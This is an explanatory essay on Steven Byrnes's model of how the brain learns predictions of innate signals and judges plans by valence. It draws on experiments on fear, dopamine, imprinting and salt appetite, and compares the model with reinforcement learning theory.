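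Most of the context is irrelevant to any one prediction, but that does no harm. In Byrnes's simplest version, the circuit tracks which context neurons tend to fire about 0.3 seconds before the supervisor, and strengthens their connections to the output. Neuroscientists call this a three-factor learning rule, because the change in each connection depends on the activity and timing of three neurons. The genes have to build the supervisor and the output, but they can't specify which neurons will represent golf. They don't need to, because learning selects the context neurons.

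A supervisory signal also provides more information than a reward. A mathematician whose proof has just failed knows that something went wrong but not what to write instead, and has to find it by trial and error. The blow to the face shows that the circuit should have triggered a flinch half a second earlier, so the circuit can correct itself directly.

Physiologists have observed a circuit much like this in the cerebellum. If a tone regularly comes just before a puff of air to the eye, a rabbit learns to close its eyelid in time. Signals about the tone reach the cerebellum along one set of fibres, and signals about the puff come from the brainstem along another. In 1986, Mauk, Steinmetz and Thompson found that electrically stimulating the source of the second set could replace the puff in training. Byrnes goes well beyond this result, guessing that the human cerebellum holds about 300,000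 short-term predictors, which reduce delays throughout the nervous system by sending signals early. He hasn't simulated the idea, and his account of motivation doesn't depend on it.

### Learning to fear spiders

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, a 2024 post, Byrnes uses the same circuit to explain the fear of spiders. He supposes that the brainstem has a crude built-in detector for small skittering things, which would also respond to centipedes and would miss a venomous spider that sits still. When the detector fires, the Steering Subsystem produces a jolt of bodily arousal. But people also get a jolt when someone tells them a spider is behind them, and no brainstem detector could respond to that.

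Some invented numbers show how a predictor could fill the gap. Let P be the predicted arousal, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let S be the innate signal, which is 1 when the detector fires. After each encounter, the prediction moves part of the way towards the signal:

new P = P + α(S − P)

Here α is the learning rate, the fraction of the error that the circuit corrects each time. Suppose α is 0.2 and a child has never seen a spider, so P starts at 0. The first encounter closes a fifth of the gap between P and 1, which raises P to 0.2. The second closes a fifth of the remaining 0.8, or 0.16, which raises P to 0.36. P reaches 0.49 after the third encounter and 0.89 after the tenth.

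In each encounter, the child's cortex represents the spider, and the predictor links that representation to arousal. Once the child has learned the name, the word "spider" activates much of the same representation. If a prediction of 0.4 is enough to cause a noticeable shiver, the word alone will cause one after three encounters.

### When the prediction becomes the signal

The word can do this only if a prediction of arousal can itself produce arousal. Byrnes proposes that the Steering Subsystem switches between two modes. In override mode, the innate circuit sets the signal according to what it detects, regardless of the prediction. In defer-to-predictor mode, the usual mode, the innate circuit detects no strong evidence either way, and the prediction becomes the signal. In both modes, the resulting signal goes back to the predictor as its training signal.

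The table continues the spider example, with the same learning rate of 0.2.

| Event | Mode | Prediction before | Signal | Error | Prediction after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First spider | Override | 0 | 1 | +1 | 0.20 |
| Second spider | Override | 0.20 | 1 | +0.80 | 0.36 |
| Third spider | Override | 0.36 | 1 | +0.64 | 0.49 |
| Someone says "spider" | Defer to predictor | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |
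| No spider appears, and the innate circuit ends the alarm | Override | 0.49 | 0 | −0.49 | 0.39 |

The fourth row shows how a prediction can sustain itself. The circuit's output is fed back as its supervisor, so the two match and there is no error to learn from. The same would have happened with a prediction of 0.1 or 0.9. Without this loop, every mention of spiders that wasn't followed by a spider would have weakened the fear, and it would soon have worn off.

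Only an override can correct a steady prediction. In Byrnes's digestion example, the innate circuit normally lets the predictor control enzyme production. An override raises production if there is food in the mouth but too few enzymes, and lowers it if production has continued for a long time without food arriving. With experience, the upward and downward overrides in a given situation come to balance, because any imbalance would keep changing the prediction.

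Byrnes's human example comes from the psychotherapist David Burns, who was afraid of heights at school. His drama teacher had him stand at the top of a 12-foot ladder until the fear went away. He was terrified for about 15 minutes, then the fear suddenly disappeared, and he came to love climbing ladders. Byrnes suggests that the fear persisted at first because Burns's predictors kept receiving the same context and confirming their own outputs. In his account, a brainstem circuit eventually forced Burns's heart rate and stress hormones back to normal, and the resulting error retrained the predictors.

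This fits the account, but it's one anecdote, and the circuit would have to learn fast. At a learning rate of 0.2, a single update would only reduce the fear from 1 to 0.8. A reader of Byrnes's posts similarly argued that if overrides are active only a small part of the time, the learning rate has to be high or the predictor will hardly learn. Fears that have faded in the laboratory also often return after a delay or in a new place, which suggests that the old association survives and that the animal has learned something new alongside it. Byrnes's simple circuit, with one prediction that goes up and down, doesn't explain this.

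### Looking further ahead

The loop also lets the circuit predict events that are minutes away. When the context changes and no override occurs, the predictor's new output becomes the training target for its output a moment earlier. If you remember that you are on your way to lunch, the prediction of food jumps, and the circuit learns to make a higher prediction in the moments before. Byrnes calls the whole loop a long-term predictor. It learns to output whatever the next override will be, or the average if chance is involved.

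It closely resembles temporal difference (TD) learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning. A TD learner estimates the value of each situation, meaning the total reward it can expect from then on, and corrects each estimate using the next one. Priestley and Akam (2026), in *Dopamine ramps as a normative consequence of dual-process control*, give the usual formula for the prediction error:

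δₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

- sₜ is the situation at time t, and sₜ₊₁ is the situation one step later.
- V(s) is the learner's current estimate of the value of situation s.
- rₜ₊₁ is the reward that arrives with the new situation.
- γ is the discount factor, usually between 0 and 1, which makes distant rewards count for less.
- δₜ is the prediction error, which is positive if things went better than V(sₜ) predicted and negative if they went worse.

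The learner then replaces V(sₜ) with V(sₜ) + αδₜ, where α is again the learning rate.

The target in the formula is the current reward plus the discounted value of what comes next, whereas Byrnes's circuit uses only one of the two at a time. If Pₜ is the prediction at time t, its error is R − Pₜ when an override supplies an innate signal R, and Pₜ₊₁ − Pₜ when no override occurs. This difference doesn't matter in a game with a single reward at the end, such as Go, but it does for the lasting pain of a stubbed toe. Byrnes says he doesn't regard forty seconds of pain as twice as bad as twenty, which fits his rule more naturally than the sum. He concedes that the sum could also fit with a more complicated reward function, and he expects the brain to do something in between.

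Textbook TD learning has trouble with long delays because each attempt passes information back by only one step. With steps of 0.3 seconds, a person would need to take roughly ten million holidays to learn to plan one a month ahead. Byrnes suggests that a thought can last through the delay. "I'm getting lunch" is active in the cortex on the bus and still active at the first bite, so once the predictor has linked this thought to food, which might take only one lunch, the thought will also trigger the prediction of food on the next bus ride. This is plausible, but Byrnes says he has only run through the algorithm in his head, not simulated it.

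### Dopamine as a prediction error

The best-known evidence that brains compute something like δ comes from dopamine neurons in the midbrain. Wolfram Schultz's group recorded from these neurons in monkeys that received a treat after a visual cue. According to The Transmitter's *What is intelligence*, once the monkeys had learned what the cue meant, the cue triggered extra dopamine and the treat no longer did. If the treat didn't come, the neurons fired below their background rate. Peter Dayan and Read Montague, then postdoctoral researchers at the Salk Institute, recognised this pattern as a TD error, and they and Schultz published the idea together in 1997.

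The formula gives the same pattern. Suppose the treat is worth 1 and there is no discounting (γ = 1). Before learning, every value is 0, so the treat produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. After learning, the cue has a value of 1. The treat now produces an error of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, while the cue, which comes without warning, produces an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. If the treat doesn't come, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

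The later paper *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* refined this account. It reports dopamine measurements from the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, in mice choosing between two options whose payoffs switched without warning. The measurements best fit the assumption that the mice predicted reward from their beliefs about which option was currently good. This is consistent with Byrnes's model, in which the predictors use the cortex's interpretation of events as context.

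*Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (2025) treats it as established that the brain weights good and bad surprises unequally when it updates these estimates. A similar bias would be useful in a fear circuit. If missed spiders changed the prediction more than false alarms did, the predictor would learn to fire even when a spider was unlikely.

### Challenges to the standard account

Some dopamine signals don't fit the formula so easily. When an animal runs towards a reward it fully expects, dopamine in the striatum often rises steadily along the way, although there should be no surprise left to signal. Priestley and Akam propose that the brain has two estimates of value, a stored one that TD learning updates slowly and an inferred one that it works out from knowledge of the surroundings. In their model, the inferred value enters the target but not the prediction:

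δₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ[kV_MB(sₜ₊₁) + (1 − k)V_TD(sₜ₊₁)] − V_TD(sₜ)

V_MB is the inferred value, V_TD is the stored one, and k is the weight given to the inferred value (0.5 in the simulations). Early in training, the stored values are close to zero while the inferred value rises as the goal gets nearer, so the error rises too.

Priestley and Akam predict that the ramps will shrink as the stored values catch up. Guru and colleagues had observed this shrinking in mice in 2020, and the ramps returned when the researchers changed which places held which rewards. The proposal keeps the prediction error, but it's a simulation, and it requires a path from the frontal cortex to the dopamine neurons that bypasses the striatum. Byrnes's circuit has no such path, because knowledge of the surroundings enters through the striatum as context.

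A rival theory called ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations) drops the prediction error. In this theory, an animal that gets a reward looks back for events that might have caused it. According to *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, dopamine then conveys how strongly an event seems to be a cause, and memory for earlier events fades more slowly when rewards are further apart. Evidence for the theory includes the steady rises in dopamine. In *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, whether these rises appeared depended on the time between trials, not on the delay from cue to reward. Prediction-error models can fit this result with extra assumptions, but those assumptions don't follow from any known principle.

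The order in which dopamine responses appear is also a problem for the standard account. On a TD model, the response to the cue and the dip when a reward fails to come should develop together, or the dip should develop first. But in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, the cue response emerged after about 25 trials without a reward, and the dip only after about 107. A TD model that learned the timing of the reward later might produce this order, but one that passes value back gradually would not. Byrnes's version doesn't pass value back gradually, so the result may be less of a problem for it. Without a simulation, though, nobody can say whether it would produce this order.

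Researchers still disagree about which theory the experiments favour. Qian and colleagues found that giving animals extra rewards weakened a learned cue more when those rewards had no cue of their own. They took this as evidence that animals learn by predicting forwards. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* calls that conclusion premature, because animals may treat two cues for the same reward as one. A reward with its own cue would then still support the general lesson that cues lead to rewards.

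Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*, question the spider example's assumption that learning depends on how often two things occur together. They found that animals' behaviour followed how much a cue revealed about the timing of a reward. A cue that means food within ten seconds is very informative if food normally comes once an hour, but much less so if it comes every twenty seconds. If they are right, learning does not happen at a fixed rate per encounter, and the effect of the child's three encounters with spiders would depend on how far apart they were.

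Byrnes's model could still hold if much of this is true. He is open to dopamine being either the supervisory signal itself or an error signal derived from it, and his solution to the problem of learned concepts requires only that some innate signal train the links from thoughts to reactions. But if dopamine's role is to help trace events back to their causes, his explanation of how predictions sustain themselves would need to be reworked, because it depends on comparing each output with the signal that follows.

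### Predicting fear, cortisol and goosebumps

Byrnes thinks the brain predicts dozens to hundreds of signals besides reward, including cortisol release, freezing and goosebumps, each with its own small group of predictor neurons. He places these neurons mainly in parts of the amygdala, the lateral septum and the nucleus accumbens. He calls all the predictors, including the one for reward, the Thought Assessors.

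The evidence is strongest for learned fear. In 1995, Bechara, Tranel and colleagues showed coloured slides to a woman with damage to the amygdala on both sides of her brain, and sounded a loud horn after slides of one colour. She could say afterwards which colour came before the horn, and the horn still made her palms sweat, but the colour alone never did. A patient with damage to the hippocampus on both sides sweated at the colour but could not report the connection. So the woman still had the innate reaction and knew the facts, but had lost the link between them, which Byrnes assigns to the predictor.

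In 2010, Johansen, Tarpley and colleagues traced the source of the training signal in rats. A foot shock made neurons fire in the amygdala and in the periaqueductal gray, a region of the brainstem. Both groups of neurons responded less when the rat expected the shock, which is how an error signal should behave. Temporarily silencing the periaqueductal gray weakened the amygdala's response and impaired learning. A signal from the Steering Subsystem therefore seems to train the amygdala, at least in part, as the model requires.

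Evidence suggests that words can also trigger a reaction in this way. In 2001, Phelps, O'Connor and colleagues told volunteers that they might get a shock when a square of a certain colour appeared. None of them received a shock, but the square still made them sweat and activated the left amygdala. Presumably they already feared shocks, and the warning made them think of one when they saw the square.

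The evidence for the other signals is thinner. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* reports that dopamine is critical for learning about events that involve no reward. This makes it more plausible that dopamine trains other predictions, but those events are very different from goosebumps. Byrnes also cites Verharen and colleagues, who in 2020 described dopamine neurons that fire in bursts when something unpleasant happens. On his map, four of the five regions these neurons seem to supervise contain predictors of this kind. In 2023, Lischinsky and colleagues found two groups of amygdala cells, with different embryonic origins, that responded in different circumstances and connected to different targets.

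These findings are compatible with hundreds of separate loops but don't show that the loops exist. Byrnes says he doesn't have "super-solid evidence either way", and he dropped one study from his case after the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw persuaded him that it had another explanation. Nobody has yet identified the switch between override and defer-to-predictor modes in any of the proposed loops. Byrnes treats the switch as a teaching device and thinks a real brain would probably blend the two signals in varying proportions.

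### Attaching the signal to the right thought

A predictor that learns from whatever came just before the signal will sometimes learn the wrong thing. Byrnes imagines daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider runs across the corner of his view. The daydream was in his cortex just before the jolt of arousal, so under this simple rule he would learn to fear Taylor Swift.

He proposes two safeguards. The first is involuntary attention. When the brainstem detector fires, it triggers an orienting reflex that turns the eyes and head towards the spider and forces the cortex to attend to what the eyes see. The daydream stops, because the same visual areas can't easily represent both an imagined dress and a real spider. The arousal continues for a moment, so the thought that now precedes it is about the spider, or about the corner of the basement where the spider appeared.

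The second safeguard is a variable learning rate. The Steering Subsystem could set the rate to zero, or close to it, whenever the cortex is imagining or remembering. The predictor would still respond to an imagined spider, so the thought could cause a shiver, but the daydream would change the predictor's connections little or not at all.

The learning rate might also drop when one train of thought interrupts another. Byrnes gives the example of doing maths homework and wondering whether to take the square root of both sides of an equation. Two tenths of a second later, a phone alarm announces an appointment. Whether the appointment is welcome has no bearing on the square root, so the learner should skip that update. Byrnes suspects that the skip is caused by a brief pause in the firing of certain striatal neurons that use the chemical messenger acetylcholine.

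Psychologists have long thought that attention affects the rate of learning, but they disagree about how. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* explains that, in Nicholas Mackintosh's theory, animals attend more to a cue that has reliably predicted reward, and so learn about it faster. In John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall's theory, they attend more to a cue whose consequences are still uncertain. Byrnes's proposal is compatible with either theory, because it concerns which thought gets any learning at all. The proposal is also less certain than the rest of the circuit. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he calls innate detectors and short-term predictors "rock-solid" in his mind, but says only that he feels pretty good about involuntary attention and variable learning rates. He says he doesn't know how the brain implements them.

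### Imprinting

In Byrnes's sketch of how goslings imprint on their mother, a crude detector in the midbrain supplies the training signal, and the learning rate drops to zero when the critical period ends.

Eckhard Hess measured the imprinting window in the 1950s. He let mallard ducklings of different ages follow a moving decoy, and later tested whether they preferred it to another model. Those that had followed it between 13 and 16 hours after hatching showed the strongest preference. Ducklings that had run further to keep up with the decoy also became more attached to it, which a purely visual training signal wouldn't explain.

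Gabriel Horn's group at Cambridge separated the crude built-in cue from the learned target. In 1985, Johnson, Bolhuis and Horn exposed some chicks to a rotating red box and others to a stuffed jungle fowl, and kept a third group in the dark. By the next day, all three groups' preferences had shifted towards the fowl, including those of the chicks that had never seen either object. In later tests, chicks liked a stuffed duck or even a polecat as much as the fowl, apparently because they responded to any animal's head and neck. When the researchers destroyed a small area of the forebrain, chicks could no longer learn to prefer the box, but they still preferred the fowl.

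So chicks have a built-in preference and a separate learned one, as the two-subsystem model would predict. Whether the built-in preference trains the learned one is less clear. Chicks readily imprint on a red box, which has no head or neck, so the training signal would have to come from something even cruder than a head-and-neck detector, such as a detector for large moving objects. Horn's group favoured a looser connection, in which the built-in preference turns the chick towards its mother and a separate system learns about whatever the chick is looking at. The built-in preference would then work more like involuntary attention than like a training signal.

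The imprinting window is also more flexible than Byrnes's sketch suggests, because learning doesn't have to stop for good. In 2012, Yamaguchi and colleagues found that a thyroid hormone opens the window in chicks, and that injecting the hormone lets chicks imprint even after the window has closed. A chemical that turns learning on and off is good evidence for the kind of control Byrnes proposes.

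A reader of Byrnes's posts argued that the recogniser perhaps shouldn't stop learning. A hatchling can't learn its mother's voice and smell in a few hours, and the way its cortex represents her may change as it grows, so a recogniser that had stopped learning would gradually get worse. The reader suggested that the recogniser could keep learning from whatever it already identified as the mother with high confidence. Byrnes replied that this might work, but might also send the recogniser "off the rails", since by then it would have no independent signal to correct it.

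## How the brain judges an imagined plan

Someone who flinches at "Fore!" hasn't decided anything. A person choosing between the gym and a café has to imagine places that aren't in front of them and then prefer one. Byrnes thinks the brain does this by repeating a short cycle:

1. The Thought Generator, which is mainly the cortex, produces a thought such as "I'm going to the gym".
2. The Thought Assessors, the learned predictors of innate signals, respond to it. Each one reports how strongly the thought points to one signal, such as a sweet taste, pain or crying. Byrnes calls the full set of reports the scorecard.
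3. The Steering Subsystem combines the scorecard with what it senses directly, such as hunger or nausea, and produces a verdict, the valence.
4. If the valence is positive, the thought persists and can start to control the muscles. If it is negative, the thought disappears and the Thought Generator produces another one.

Valence is closer to motivation than to pleasure. The thought of going to the dentist may be very unpleasant, but in this model its overall valence must be positive, or the patient would turn back.

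"Thought" covers everything the cortex is doing at a given moment, including what the person sees, remembers and intends. Some of this is outside the person's control. Someone at a desk in Boston can't sincerely think that she is scuba diving off Madagascar, because her senses contradict it. She could still have many other thoughts next, and valence selects among them.

The scorecard is Byrnes's answer to the symbol grounding problem, because its entries are the same in everyone and genes can build circuits that use them. For instance, imagining kittens shivering in cold rain can raise the entry for crying enough to bring on tears.

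Byrnes thinks people compare plans mostly by thinking of them in turn. Going to the gym and going to the café would need different patterns in the same neurons, so the cortex can't hold both at once. If the second thought has a lower valence than the first, it fades and the first one comes back. Some evidence that animals consider options in turn comes from a 2007 study in which Johnson and Redish recorded from the hippocampus of rats that had paused at a fork in a maze. They found activity that represented one path ahead and then the other. The recordings show that rats can imagine their options in sequence, but they don't show which part of the brain judges those options.

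### Actor and critic

Many reinforcement learning programs have two parts, an actor that selects actions and a critic that estimates how much reward to expect. Byrnes's Thought Generator is roughly an actor combined with a model of the world. His critic is the Thought Assessor that predicts valence. He places it in the striatum and guesses that in rodents it takes up about a fifth of the striatum and closely related structures. Each of the hundreds of other assessors takes up a tiny fraction of one percent.

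The analogy fails in several places. A textbook critic produces one number, and the program has no equivalent of the rest of the scorecard. The textbook also keeps the critic's estimate separate from the reward, whereas in Byrnes's defer-to-predictor mode the estimate becomes the actual valence. Finally, textbook rewards depend only on the situation and the action, but Byrnes argues that rewards in the brain also depend on what the animal is thinking. For example, two people can be sitting in the same room doing nothing, and one of them can feel awful because she is remembering an insult.

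### From one bite of cake to a plan

Byrnes illustrates the cycle with prinsesstårta, a Swedish cream cake. He supposes that he first tried it two years ago. Before the first bite, he would have said it would be good, but his Thought Assessors would have predicted only a mild reaction, because believing something isn't enough to adjust them.

When he took the bite, built-in circuits in his brainstem responded to the sugar and fat with salivation, hormones and a strong positive valence. The reaction was bigger than the assessors had predicted, so they learned to predict it whenever he thought "I'm eating prinsesstårta".

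Byrnes calls this credit assignment. The credit can go to the wrong thought, as it did with the spider and the daydream about Taylor Swift. For example, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett once felt butterflies in her stomach on a date and took them for love, but she was coming down with the flu.

Wanting the cake still isn't a plan to get it. Byrnes's explanation starts from a series of thoughts, each more "real" than the one before:

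- idly musing about the cake
- wondering how to get one
- having a plan that would work
- deciding to carry it out
- lifting the fork

He thinks the assessors learn very early in life that the most real thoughts come just before the event itself, and that less real thoughts often come just before more real ones. So once the cake seems good, all these thoughts gain some positive valence, and the more real a thought is, the more it gains. Moving from musing to planning raises the valence, so the plan persists, while slipping back into musing lowers it.

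Byrnes says he has no rigorous model of this part of the account and doesn't know what realness corresponds to in the brain. Part of it may be how strongly the cortex activates the concept. A 2025 experiment by Nadine Dijkstra, Stephen Fleming and colleagues gives this some support. People were more likely to judge that they had really seen a faint pattern when activity in a visual area was stronger, even if they had only imagined it.

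### The same two plans, hungry and full

A toy calculation shows how valence can change without any learning. Suppose someone on a sofa is considering two thoughts, getting up to eat the cake on the table and staying under the blanket. Three assessors report how much food, warmth and exertion each thought implies, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Steering Subsystem applies one fixed rule:

valence = (2 × hunger × food) + warmth − exertion

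Hunger also runs from 0 to 1, and the Steering Subsystem senses it directly.

| Thought | Food | Warmth | Exertion | Valence at hunger 0.2 | Valence at hunger 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get up and eat the cake | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 1.14 |
| Stay under the blanket | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The blanket ranks above the cake after a meal, but the cake ranks higher before one, when hunger is above about 0.56. The assessors' outputs and the rule are the same in both cases.

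The numbers are invented, but *Reward Bases*, a published model of animal learning, uses the same kind of sum. In that model, the reward in situation x is r(x) = Σ mᵢrᵢ(x), where each rᵢ is one component of reward and mᵢ is the current strength of the drive for it.

If the brain instead stored a single learned value for each plan, a person who had only eaten this cake on a full stomach would have stored values of 0.02 and 0.60. Hunger would make no difference until they had eaten the cake while hungry. Experimenters can tell the two kinds of brain apart by putting an animal into a bodily state it has never been in before.

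### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

Salt deficiency is a good state to use because laboratory rats on ordinary feed don't normally experience it. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, used 12 rats, each with a small tube implanted to deliver liquid straight into its mouth. A metal lever came out of the wall with a distinctive sound, and then the tube delivered a squirt of water about three times as salty as the sea. A second lever, on the opposite wall, was followed by a squirt of sugar solution, and a third was followed by nothing.

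The rats went through at least 50 pairings of levers and squirts. They learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever. Some pressed themselves against the far wall when the salt lever appeared.

One night the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of salt deficiency. The next day they presented the levers again, without any squirts. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and gnawed it, and they pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Such strong salt had always tasted disgusting to them. They treated the sugar lever as before and still ignored the third lever, so the drugs hadn't simply made them more interested in levers in general.

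Near the end of the lever's appearance, more than 80% of the rats also made the mouth movements rats make when they taste something pleasant. After the rats' salt levels had recovered, Robinson and Berridge tested them again, and the lever lost much of its attraction. The rats hadn't tasted the strong salt since the day of the deficiency test, so they hadn't relearned that it was disgusting.

In separate rats, the researchers measured Fos, a protein that cells make after a burst of activity. Fos levels in the nucleus accumbens were highest when a rat was short of salt and also saw the salt lever. Salt deficiency alone had a smaller effect.

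Byrnes explains this with the scorecard. The valence assessor had learned to predict a negative valence for the lever, and another assessor predicted the taste of salt. The drugs changed neither prediction, but the Steering Subsystem has a built-in rule that salt is good when the body is short of it, so it overrode the negative prediction. Such a rule would plausibly evolve, since a serious salt deficiency can kill.

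*Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024) raises another possibility. The rats may have been slightly short of salt now and then while growing up, and their feed may have tasted slightly salty. Their valence assessor could then have learned that salt is good when they were short of it, and generalized this to a much saltier taste. Byrnes doesn't think this is the most likely explanation, but he says it is worth checking.

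### What Berridge thinks happened

Berridge explains the result with his theory of incentive salience, the quality that makes a cue "wanted". *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces the idea to the psychologists Dalbir Bindra and Frederick Toates. Toates suggested in the 1980s that an animal's bodily state affects how strongly it is attracted to a learned cue for food, as well as to the food itself.

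In the mathematical version, the animal's current state adds a term, log κ, to the cue's learned value. When the animal is in the same state as during learning, κ is 1 and log κ is 0, so the cue keeps its learned value. If that value is −2 and salt deficiency raises κ to 50, the cue's value becomes about −2 + 3.9 = 1.9. Adding a term can make a negative value positive, which multiplying it by a positive number cannot do.

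The equation doesn't explain why κ should rise for the salt lever and not for the sugar lever. Dayan and Berridge (2014) argue in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* that the lever must evoke the saltiness of what is coming, as well as how bad it was before. Byrnes's salt assessor does this too, so the two accounts are more similar than their vocabulary suggests. They differ mainly over where the brain turns saltiness into a new value. Byrnes places the rule for this in the hypothalamus and brainstem, while Robinson and Berridge emphasise the dopamine system and its targets, including the nucleus accumbens.

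*Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens had no effect on animals' appetite for salt, which makes accumbens dopamine look less essential. But wanting to consume salt is different from being drawn to a lever that predicts it, so the result doesn't decide between the two accounts.

A more conventional approach adds bodily needs to an ordinary reinforcement learner. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* does this with a measure of how far the body is from its healthy balance, so the same salty taste can have different effects in different states. This works well when a rat is tasting salt, but predicting the change in advance is harder. Byrnes points out that a planner that had to learn its reward function from experience would have no data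 on salt deficiency. It might assume that nothing had changed, or become uncertain and explore, whereas the rats went straight to the lever.

### Rats that didn't want sugar-water

*The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* describes another well-known experiment that seems to show the opposite. Hungry rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for food pellets and the other for sugar-water. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty. The rats preferred the action that brought sugar-water only if they had previously drunk it while thirsty.

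Byrnes attributes the difference to timing. The salt squirt came as soon as the lever withdrew, whereas the thirsty rats had to act, walk to a dispenser and push open a flap before they could drink. He proposes that most Thought Assessors respond only to what will happen within seconds, while the valence assessor responds to events much further in the future. On this account, when the rat thought about the lever, the Steering Subsystem received no signal that a drink was coming, so its built-in rule about thirst was not triggered.

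A detail from an earlier study by Bernard Balleine supports him. Rats learned to press a lever for food while hungry, then had access to the lever again when full. They still pressed it often but rarely opened the flap to get the food, so being full seemed to affect them more when they were nearer to the food.

The psychologist Anthony Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon in the afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick in the evening. The next morning he happily set off to buy more watermelon, and felt nauseous only when he got close enough to see it.

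Salt experiments with levers are harder to explain. In 1983, Dickinson and Nicholas gave rats access to saltwater behind one door and plain water behind another. For some rats a lever opened the saltwater door, and for others it opened the plain one. When the researchers later made the rats short of salt, both groups pressed the lever equally often, and more than they would have otherwise. Byrnes suggests that being in the cage triggered a weak prediction of salt. This would raise the valence of whatever the rat thought of doing, and pressing the lever was an obvious thing to do. The explanation fits the results, but he proposed it after they were known.

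So the sofa calculation should hold for a cake within reach, but it might fail for a rat if the cake were across town. Humans seem to be less limited. Byrnes imagines ordering a cake for next week while feeling sick. He knows he'll be well by then, yet the call still feels faintly disgusting, which suggests the assessor for eating has some influence a week ahead. In January 2026 he added that his original contrast was too simple, because Dickinson would probably have felt queasy at the idea of the watermelon after gagging on it.

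### Final and instrumental wants

Byrnes thinks the brain lacks the division people often make between final wants, for things they value in themselves, and instrumental wants, for things that are useful. The Steering Subsystem computes the valence of "I'm going to the bank" the same way as that of "I'm eating cake", and it keeps no record of why a thought scores well.

Steven Byrnes gives the example of his first smartphone. At first, he took it out of his pocket because he was thinking "I'm going to get my phone and check Twitter", and checking Twitter was the part that appealed to him. After enough repetitions, credit assignment had given reaching for the phone a positive valence of its own, and he found himself pulling it out without knowing why.

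Byrnes also mentions a survey in which Spencer Greenberg asked people about their final goals. Some included the existence of beautiful things, even deep underground where nobody would ever see them. Byrnes points out that many people would have to stop and think about whether they agree. If the brain kept a list of final goals, they could presumably consult it. But people are also slow to report many things that their brains do store, so this is only a hint that the brain keeps no such list.

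The same mechanism makes a plan's appeal depend on how a person thinks of it. A thought picks out some features of an outcome and leaves out others, and the assessors can respond only to what is in the thought. Byrnes illustrates this with a choice of prizes:

- A: five lovely plates
- B: five lovely plates and ten ugly ones
- C: five plates of acceptable quality

Some people might choose B over A because B contains more, and C over B because the average plate in C is better. The same people would choose A over C, so their preferences would be circular. A reader objected that choosing C over B makes no sense, since anyone with B could throw away the ugly plates. Byrnes replied that many people wouldn't think of splitting the set, especially if the plates were mixed together.

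Nobody seems to have run this exact experiment, but published findings about sets of crockery are similar. Byrnes expects circular preferences here because each comparison brings a different feature to mind. Under a theory in which people rank outcomes, such preferences would have to be a mistake.

### Why not just think happy thoughts?

A system that keeps pleasant thoughts and drops unpleasant ones seems likely to fall into wishful thinking. A man who can't pay his rent could imagine being rich, and any thought of the unpaid rent would disappear as soon as it occurred to him.

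Byrnes replies in part that people can't believe whatever they like. The senses and the learned model of the world limit what the Thought Generator can produce, and the Thought Assessors learn from what happens. A person can imagine a rich meal, but if no food follows that kind of thought, the assessors should learn to expect less from it. Some unpleasant thoughts also persist regardless of valence. A bad itch is hard to ignore, and so is a serious worry, which Byrnes counts as a form of involuntary attention.

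A reader strengthened the objection with the example of someone who wants cake from a baker who doesn't take cards. Vividly imagining a mouthful of cake activates the concept of eating it far more strongly than looking up a cash machine on a map does, yet only the search for cash is likely to lead to cake. Byrnes answered that people can tell a plan from a fantasy when they examine their own thoughts, so the cortex must contain signals that distinguish the two. The valence assessor would learn early in life that plans lead to better results. Fantasies would keep a little value because they sometimes turn into plans and some trigger innate rewards directly.

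He later rewrote this part of his account, partly because of the exchange. The new version depends on signals that nobody has identified, although the ability to tell plans from fantasies is familiar.

Research on motivated reasoning suggests that people are biased in about the way this would predict. In a 1990 review, the psychologist Ziva Kunda concluded that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only if they can find reasons that seem sound. In a 1992 experiment by Peter Ditto and David Lopez, students tested their saliva with a strip of paper that never changed colour. Those who believed that no change meant a health problem waited longer before accepting the result, and more of them repeated the test. In Byrnes's terms, the thought "the test is finished" had a negative valence, so other thoughts replaced it for a while, but the strip stayed the same colour and the students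 eventually accepted the result.

Other evidence is more doubtful. In 2011, Tali Sharot and colleagues asked people to estimate their risk of various misfortunes, told them the average risk and asked again. People changed their estimates more when the news was good. Punit Shah and colleagues argued in 2016 that the method could produce this pattern even if people revised their estimates without bias.

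Some independent evidence supports the distinction between plans and fantasies. In 2002, Gabriele Oettingen and Doris Mayer reported that graduates who expected to find a good job sent out more applications and did better than those who didn't. Graduates who often had pleasant fantasies about finding one did worse. So expecting and fantasising have different effects on action, as Byrnes's model requires. This answers the objection to his model, but it doesn't favour the model over its alternatives, because most theories in which wishes influence thinking could also accommodate these results.

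### One system or two?

The best-known rival in neuroscience is a 2005 theory by Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan, in which the brain has two separate systems for choosing actions. A planning system works through a tree of possible consequences and adds up their value. A habit system stores one value for each action, but not what the action leads to. Planning takes a lot of computation but needs less experience than learning stored values, which can then be used instantly. When the systems disagree, the one with the less uncertain estimate controls behaviour. Planning should therefore dominate early in training and habit later.

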